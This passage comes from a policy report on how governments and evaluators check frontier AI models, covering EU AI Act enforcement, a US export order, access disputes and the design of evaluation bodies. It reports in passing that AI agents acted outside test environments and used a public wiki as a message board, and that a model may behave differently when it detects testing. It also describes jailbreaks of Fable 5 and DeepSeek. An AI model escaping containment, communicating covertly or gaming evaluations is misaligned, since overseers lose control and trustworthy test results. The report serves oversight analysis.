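| Request for information | 91 | The Commission needs documents to check compliance, or the Act's scientific panel makes a justified request | It must answer by a deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel | It must give access to the model, which can include source code |
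| Demand for measures | 93(1)(a) and (b) | The provider needs to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, or an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | It must comply or add safeguards |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | The Commission finds this "necessary and appropriate" | It must limit or end the model's availability in the EU |
| Fine | 101 | The provider breaks the rules or refuses any step above, intentionally or negligently | It can lose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

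Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control as examples.

The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when they aren't enough. The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" before demanding measures. If the provider then promises safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. The provider would then be legally required to make the kind of fix that AISI obtains through goodwill.

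Under Article 93, the Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The clause on restriction and recall doesn't mention an evaluation, so in principle the Commission could restrict a model it had never tested. A company would probably challenge that in court, where the Commission would find its decision harder to defend without a test report.

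Fines can follow at any stage, including for a misleading answer to the first request. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimated that a fine at the ceiling of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He put the ceiling at 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets it at 3% for those failures too.

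In the decision rule from the theory section, M is the expected penalty, so the chance of a fine matters as much as its size. If Alphabet saw a 1% chance of a €9 billion fine, M would be €90 million. Alphabet has some reason to think the chance is low in the short run, because the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce it. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening a case in December 2023, which is much longer than AI developers take to replace their models.

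### The code of practice and the scientific panel

The EU AI Act states duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has not. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way. Christoph reports that the European Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned others to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes a company's dealings with the Commission easier, but the companies most likely to sign are those that already meet most of the code, because they give up little by joining.

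The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's criteria for a model with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of members must approve it, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

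An alert from the EU's scientific panel gives the AI Office grounds to evaluate a model, but the Office can decide not to. The panel still has a more direct route to a decision than the UN's AI panel or the International AI Safety Report, whose findings trigger no legal procedure. Its members can raise a concern before a company admits to one, though they may struggle to find evidence if the company keeps its test results private.

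### What the Commission did between August and December 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had not restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model under the AI Act, and it had not imposed a fine. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced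 models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, it sent the other set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

On 11 September a journalist asked the European Commission about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their test environments. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra 17 days after Regnier's reply. It cited its own researchers' concerns, though the threat of a recall may have added to the pressure.

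OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Euronews report that the Office had found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 6 November, the Office asked both for details of their incidents. The companies had a legal duty to report incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that they had filed reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

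*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the November questions also covered how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The replies could show whether either company had changed its practices because of the Commission, but the Commission was still assessing them in December. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

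Article 2(8) of the Act would complicate those proceedings, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the best-known incidents happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Regnier disagrees. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he says the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 partly supports him, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. His argument looks stronger for a model already on sale when the company tests it than for one that never reaches the market.

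The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims and to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market.

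### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

The ban covers tools that someone designed for this purpose, such as "nudification" apps. It can also cover an ordinary image generator. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that such a system is illegal if two conditions hold:

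- The banned output is reasonably foreseeable, and users can reproduce it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

This gives a test result legal weight. If a tester shows that a simple prompt repeatedly gets past an image generator's filter, that result is evidence on both conditions. The provider would then have to repair the filter or risk losing the right to offer the system in the EU.

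There is little public evidence of what providers changed to meet the deadline. The clearest earlier change was at X, where users had been making sexualised images of real people with xAI's chatbot Grok. In January 2026 X limited image generation to paying users and then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The EU hadn't yet adopted the ban, and X was already under pressure from regulators in several countries, so the ban can't have been the main cause. The scandal probably influenced both X and the legislators.

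On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times (2026). App stores can remove a product when its small foreign developer ignores the regulator.

### Postponed duties and missing authorities

The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that introduced the ban, also postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions and policing. These rules were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts will follow on 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

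Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the official reasons. The Commission and the member states share enforcement of the Act (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026), and states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025. Some arrangements were still unsettled more than a year later. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator's mandate to check the labelling of AI content was due to end on 31 December 2026. Its successor's instructions don't mention supervision under the Act, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026).

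The postponement could change when companies launch products. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company with a nearly finished recruitment tool therefore has a reason to release it before the new date.

### ChatGPT in Italy and Meta AI in Europe

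Europe's data protection authorities have already stopped or delayed AI products under the General Data Protection Regulation, which predates the AI Act. The regulation lets them order a company to stop processing personal data. A chatbot can't operate without processing its users' messages, so such an order can amount to a ban.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A fault had recently shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, lacked a legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

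In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, rely on consent or "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training, let people object or have false information corrected or erased, and ask users their age. It also had to plan a stronger age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to training and an age question.

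Although the Garante did not test what the model could do, this case meets the three criteria for a claim of influence better than any of the voluntary tests of frontier models. ChatGPT stayed available in neighbouring countries, so the order almost certainly caused the Italian shutdown. The later changes closely matched conditions that the Garante had already published. OpenAI may have planned some of the privacy controls anyway, but it is unlikely to have introduced all of them in those four weeks by chance.

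In June 2024 Meta was about to start training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has legal power to supervise Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, asked Meta to wait. Meta paused the training and said it couldn't launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, because without local data the product would be "second-rate".

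Meta launched Meta AI in the EU in March 2025 with text chat but without some features available in the United States, such as image generation. Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. It could therefore have offered some version without that data earlier, so the Irish regulator's request explains the training pause better than it explains the full nine-month delay to the assistant. Meta began training on European posts in May 2025, after giving people more notice and an easier way to object. The regulator said its review had led to these changes.

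### Safer products, or the same products withheld

Supporters of European regulation can argue that companies use a delayed launch to make a product safer, while critics can argue that Europeans simply wait longer for the same product or never get it. If the supporters are right, the European version should include changes that the regulator asked for, whereas critics would expect the company to release the product unchanged or sell it only outside Europe.

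| Product | What happened in the EU | What had changed on arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Offline in Italy for four weeks | Privacy information, a right to object and an age question |
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | Launched in July, almost four months after the US and UK, following questions from the Irish regulator | More information and controls for users |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Launched about nine months after Meta postponed it | Fewer features, and no training on EU users' data |
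| Llama 3.2 models that process images, 2024 | Meta's licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | No European version |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2025 | Launched in April, about five months after the US | No announced safety change |

The ChatGPT and Bard cases support the first reading, though the improvements concerned privacy and had little to do with cyberattacks or weapons. Llama 3.2 supports the second, because Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation and gave the same models to users elsewhere. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, so its delay is weak evidence about AI safety law. A company that wants weaker rules also has a reason to blame the regulator when its product isn't ready.

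Some delays come from US restrictions rather than European rules. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had limited the model's distribution abroad, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

Keeping a model out of Europe protects people there from some harms, such as a chatbot misusing their data, but does much less against a model that acts over the internet. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Agents can reach European websites even if the model that runs them is not sold in Europe.

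## How governments decide who may test, use and export AI models

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act, but in June 2026 its government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

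Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access returned the next day.

### The legal basis for the June order

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export a particular product. It had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

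In the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither fits well. The rule applies only to those countries, while the order covered foreigners from everywhere. A person who types a question and reads the answer also never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce's earlier rules treated an export as handing over the technology itself, and cloud computing as a service outside the controls.

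Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. But the department's rules on releases to foreigners exempt the version of a program sold to customers, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct much of the source code from it. Lawfare was less sceptical and considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

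### Whether a test prompted the order

The order came after researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 100 security experts and executives made a similar argument in an open letter, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

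Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that issued the letter, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He also said no other department had reviewed the order, because letters of this kind don't require it. Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the concerns to reviewers at the National Security Agency as well as to Amazon. Neither CAISI nor the NSA has published a finding from before 12 June, and Transformer found little sign that CAISI's tests had mattered.

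The government had other reasons to be hard on Anthropic. Earlier that year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. Officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the government to set up the review process in Trump's new executive order. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using Amazon's method. Anthropic said nobody from the White House had raised this suspicion with the company.

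Amazon's finding still passes the three tests for a claim of influence fairly well. It came before the order, officials had it, and without it they would have struggled to justify withdrawing a three-day-old product. The government's quarrel with Anthropic may explain why officials reacted so strongly to a flaw the company considered minor. An outside finding therefore led to a withdrawn release, the highest grade of change, but it came from a private company, and the government that acted on it already distrusted the developer.

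CAISI's part in lifting the controls is better documented. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict may have reassured officials, but it doesn't explain why they changed their minds, because it applied to the old safeguards too. Anthropic's promises may have mattered as much. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

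### American review before release

The review process that Anthropic had failed to wait for is formally voluntary. Trump said in Executive Order 14409 that his administration would not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He told agencies to design the framework by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), so Anthropic could not have used it in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary only in form, because it creates classified benchmarks and a review period that the government manages.

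The June suspension gave developers a reason to take part in the review. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the order. No law requires the review, but it is partly binding because developers can't decline an export control.

The strength of the threat depends on how long the review delays a launch. Suppose a developer cares only about days of lost sales and expects another 18-day shutdown if the government objects. If the review delays its launch by three days, waiting is worthwhile when the developer puts the chance of a shutdown above one in six. If the review delays the launch by 30 days, waiting is never worthwhile by this measure, because the delay is longer than the shutdown. In practice, waiting may still be worthwhile, because the 30 days can overlap with the developer's own preparations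 and a shutdown may drive customers away for good. Doubts about Commerce's legal authority weaken the threat, since a developer that expects to win in court has less to fear.

Within weeks of the suspension, OpenAI complied with a government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials had approved. The government clearly narrowed the model's audience, but officials cited the model's advanced capabilities as the reason, and no report connects the request to a particular test result. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers work alongside the government's testers.

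Supporters of early review argue that a government can do little about a dangerous model once it is on sale. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, accepts this but compares the American approach with China's. Since 2023, China has required some public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the state, under a system that also controls speech. He warns that an American review without legal limits, deadlines or a right of appeal could turn into licensing. The June order supports part of that warning, since Commerce imposed it privately and had published no standard for how strong a safeguard has to be. In October the administration went further when its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters (2026).

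### The dispute over AISI's access

American policy also affected which foreign governments could test American models. In September 2026 the UK's AISI lost early access to some of them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations. AISI has no access. |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. |
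| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials have tested them. |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg. |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request. |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. |

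The White House's request may not be the reason AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, though some reports treat it that way. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) follows Politico in presenting AISI's lack of the model as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request. But Politico reported the request 23 days after the launch, and the coverage gives no date for when it was made. If officials made it shortly before the releases of 22 September, it can't explain a decision that Anthropic had taken by 1 September.

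An earlier request or a standing policy could explain why Anthropic didn't give AISI the model. A senior American official told Politico that testing at home first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was coordinating with the government to expand access, which suggests that officials had a say. The company also had its own reason for caution after the events of June. It doesn't seem to have singled out Britain, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit. American policy therefore probably contributed to the decision, but there is no good evidence that the request reported on 24 September contributed to it.

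ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so the official's description of the policy should also be read with care. Both accounts can be true if American testers went first. The stated aim was to secure American computer systems before sharing a model with partners, which would delay AISI's tests but not prevent them.

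The dispute provides something close to a natural experiment on whether developers need AISI's approval to release a model. If they did, they would have held their models back until AISI could test them. Mythos 5.1 came out without AISI's involvement, and the three models of 22 September came out while the White House was reportedly asking developers to keep new models from AISI. There is no report that any of these developers waited. Google had also announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, almost two weeks before Narayan said that AISI was testing it, though AISI may have started earlier.

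So both companies were willing to release a model without a British test. Whether AISI's tests make models safer is a separate question, and the dispute says little about it:

- American testers still had access and could have found the same faults.
- The new models may have inherited repairs that AISI had prompted in earlier ones.
- The disruption lasted about six weeks, which leaves little time for missed faults to come to light.
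- Mythos 5.1 went only to approved organisations, so fewer people were in a position to discover its faults.

Researchers could later compare the serious faults that users found in these models with those in models AISI had tested beforehand. But there are only four of these models, so one extra fault could change the result. It is also unclear how much access AISI lost, because ministers never confirmed that the loss went beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express.

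AISI regained access through diplomacy. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III at which ministers met technology executives. Neither mentioned a British test result. AISI still had access in November, when it tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

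### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments have also restricted foreign models that their officials or citizens were using. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones, and its free app quickly became popular. Several governments restricted the app within weeks.

| Government | Decision | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | The data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, 30 January 2025 | Inadequate answers about what it collected and where it stored it |
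| Taiwan | Government bodies may not use it, from early February | Data could leak to China |
| Australia | Government devices may not carry it, 4 February | Security agencies judged the risk unacceptable |
| South Korea | New downloads stop from 15 February to 28 April | Failure to meet privacy law |
| Czech Republic | Public bodies may not use it, July | The national cyber agency warned about data transfers and Chinese law |

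CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, after all of these decisions. It found that agents built on the company's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

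CAISI's evaluation can't have caused the earlier bans. The governments worried about where the app sent people's data, whereas CAISI mostly measured how the models behaved. A ministry that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would keep its data there, but attackers could still easily manipulate the model. CAISI's results could therefore have justified a wider restriction than most governments had imposed.

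The American government would probably have discouraged the use of DeepSeek whatever CAISI found, because it commissioned the tests to promote American AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for political bias, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This motive doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for small differences in method to explain.

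A regulator's finding had more effect in South Korea, where the privacy regulator established that DeepSeek's app had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek suspended downloads on the regulator's recommendation, then revised its privacy terms and stopped sending the typed text before the app returned. The regulator had legal powers and examined a specific practice that the company could change, much as Italy's authority had done with ChatGPT in 2023. Both authorities were national privacy regulators, and no international body's assessment led to any of the decisions in the table.

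### The US–China dialogue

The bans treat Chinese AI as a danger, but in September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to discuss dangers they share. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump calls "super intelligence", with the next meeting due by November. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents as well. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what either side would have to tell the other.

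A planned exchange of testing methods would be easier than an exchange of results, because two governments can compare methods, such as how to stop an agent from leaving a test environment, without revealing how capable their models are. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning that a rival is close behind can make both sides less careful. Incident reports are harder to share without revealing capabilities, because a warning that an agent has broken out of a secure system also reveals that somebody has built an agent that can do this.

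In November Trump and Xi met again in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this, so the public evidence is Bessent's account. A narrower agreement from November 2024 is better documented. President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting.

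No known test or scientific assessment led to the 2026 understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, supported it but told VOA that there were still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Human involvement is also a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved. Liao warned that commanders under pressure might rely on such recommendations. Testers could measure how often officers catch a wrong recommendation when they have little time, so both governments would know whether human involvement prevents mistakes.

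### The talks on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, governments have discussed machines that choose and attack targets by themselves. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

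The group and the conference both work by consensus, so any member can block a binding agreement. Supporters say this keeps the main military powers in the talks, and that a ban without them would restrain only countries with few such weapons. Critics say it lets those powers delay indefinitely. The UN General Assembly votes by majority and can show how isolated the objectors are, but it can't bind them. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three opposed. A year later the United States voted against a similar resolution. At the summit in China, held the same month as the review conference, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

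The experts hear technical evidence, but they have no laboratory and no right to examine a weapon. Under the guiding principles, each state assesses risks itself as part of designing and testing a weapon. The main disagreement is over whether existing humanitarian law is enough or a new treaty should ban some systems. Test results could inform that choice, for instance by showing how often a system mistakes civilians for soldiers. But a state that considers existing law sufficient could respond to a high error rate by improving the weapon and still refuse a treaty. States that object to machines deciding to kill would oppose even an accurate weapon.

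## Design choices that give an evaluation body more influence

The Geneva experts can't examine a weapon, and any member state can block what they propose. Governments setting up an AI evaluation body could avoid both limits. The cases so far suggest that six design choices affect whether anyone acts on the body's findings.

### Guaranteed access

A body with a legal right to examine models can report a bad result without fearing that the developer will withhold its next model. The clearest evidence comes from Iraq, where nuclear inspectors discovered a secret enrichment programme only after the Security Council widened their access.

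Earlier access also gives an evaluation body more influence, because by the release date a developer has already paid for training and promised the product to customers, so it has strong reasons to go ahead. The law that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026 would also require a risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model and when its own staff start using one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

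One drawback of giving an evaluation body a legal right of access is that more people handle valuable secrets. The main objection is that the right doesn't guarantee access, as inspectors found in Iran. National regulators can enforce their rights more easily than international ones because they can go to court, while an international body needs the host government's help.

### Enough time and staff

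Extra time mainly helps testers find rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, a test with n runs misses it entirely with probability

(1 − p)^n

A test with 100 runs has about a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, and a test with 300 runs has about a 5% chance. If the failure is ten times rarer, testers need about 3,000 runs to keep the chance of missing it at 5%. Rare failures still matter for a popular product, because a 1% failure rate at a million uses a day means 10,000 failures daily.

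Long tasks make these numbers hard to reach. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 to solve AISI's hardest cyber test. At that rate, 300 runs in sequence would take 66 days, more than twice the early-access period that American policy allows. Running them 50 at a time would take less than two days and cost about $15,000, but reading the results at half an hour each would take one person 150 hours, or about four weeks of work. Automated graders are faster, but they disagreed with human reviewers in about a quarter of cases in the Network's tests of agents.

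CAISSI has about a sixth of AISI's budget and far more domestic models to test. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin note that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. They put CAISSI's budget at $15 million a year, which would have allowed about $250,000 per model if it had tested all 59.

Private evaluators are growing faster. METR, the nonprofit that compared companies' safety frameworks, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The consulting firm Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company would therefore invest an average of at least $200 million a year, more than 13 times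 CAISSI's budget.

Longer tests also delay useful products and may not fix the main weakness of the results. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, another 200 runs will repeat the same error. In practice, runs are also rarely independent, since 300 attempts at one task provide little evidence about a failure that only another task would trigger.

### Thresholds agreed before the test

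A developer that accepts a threshold in advance finds it harder to argue later that a bad result doesn't matter. The best evidence is the Basel reviews, in which officials quickly corrected hundreds of banking rules that departed from a text they had already agreed to.

Thresholds work less well when the developer can withdraw them on its own. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Transformer that the company had hoped the promise might lead to an international treaty or legislation, but neither had happened by then.

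A useful threshold also comes with a stated consequence for crossing it. Lee and Hedlin describe a framework that the Chinese developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI are preparing for open models. Developers could publish a "green" model in full. They would release a "yellow" model in stages, with controlled access for vetted researchers, and hold back a "red" one until a review was complete.

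A fixed threshold will misclassify some models by chance. Suppose a body blocks any model that fails more than 5 times in 100 runs. A model with a true failure rate of 4% will exceed the limit in about 21% of tests, and one with a true rate of 7% will pass in about 29%. If the developer of the second model can take the test three times and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to 64%. The rule therefore has to specify the threshold, the number of runs and the number of attempts.

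Thresholds also go out of date, which is the main objection to writing them into law. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cyber test, but two models solved it.

### What happens if the body objects

If a product needs approval, an unresolved dispute keeps it off the market, whereas without that requirement the regulator has to win the dispute before anything changes. The best evidence comes from the ban on methyl bromide, because governments that couldn't agree on exemptions had to meet again or let the ban apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a product can stay on the market while a dispute is unresolved.

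If release requires approval, every slow or mistaken review keeps a useful model off the market, including models that help defenders find flaws in their own software. A small agency might also respond to a backlog by approving almost everything. One compromise would be to give the body a fixed period to object. An objection made in time would block the release until a named official publicly overruled it. If the body didn't object, the release could go ahead. This would protect developers from indefinite delay, but only a well-staffed body could review models properly in that time.

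### A penalty from outside the body

An evaluation body without the power to punish can still have influence if others act on its findings. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights after an ICAO audit, and Thailand then rebuilt its regulator. If an AI model did badly in an evaluation, governments could refuse to buy it, insurers could raise premiums, and cloud companies could decline to host it.

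A penalty usually also hurts whoever applies it. For example, a ministry that refuses the best model has to use a worse one. Outsiders may also punish developers for their own reasons. American officials already distrusted Anthropic when they acted on Amazon's finding about Fable 5. If outsiders regularly used an evaluation body's reports to pursue their own quarrels with developers, developers would be less willing to talk to its staff.

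### Independence from developers and host governments

People who distrust a developer, or the country that hosts the testers, will believe a finding only if neither the developer nor that country could have changed it. The World Bank discontinued its Doing Business ranking after the discovery that staff had altered China's figures.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI provide access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. A company could end an evaluation by withdrawing either.

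Lee and Hedlin suggest letting an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. An association would still answer to the companies that fund it. An agency would be more independent of those companies but would expose the auditors to political pressure, which foreign governments would notice. The main objection to strict independence is that auditors who kept away from developers would learn less about how the developers' safeguards work. AISI's staff, by contrast, met with OpenAI's staff weekly in 2025.

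### Who would have to agree to the main proposals

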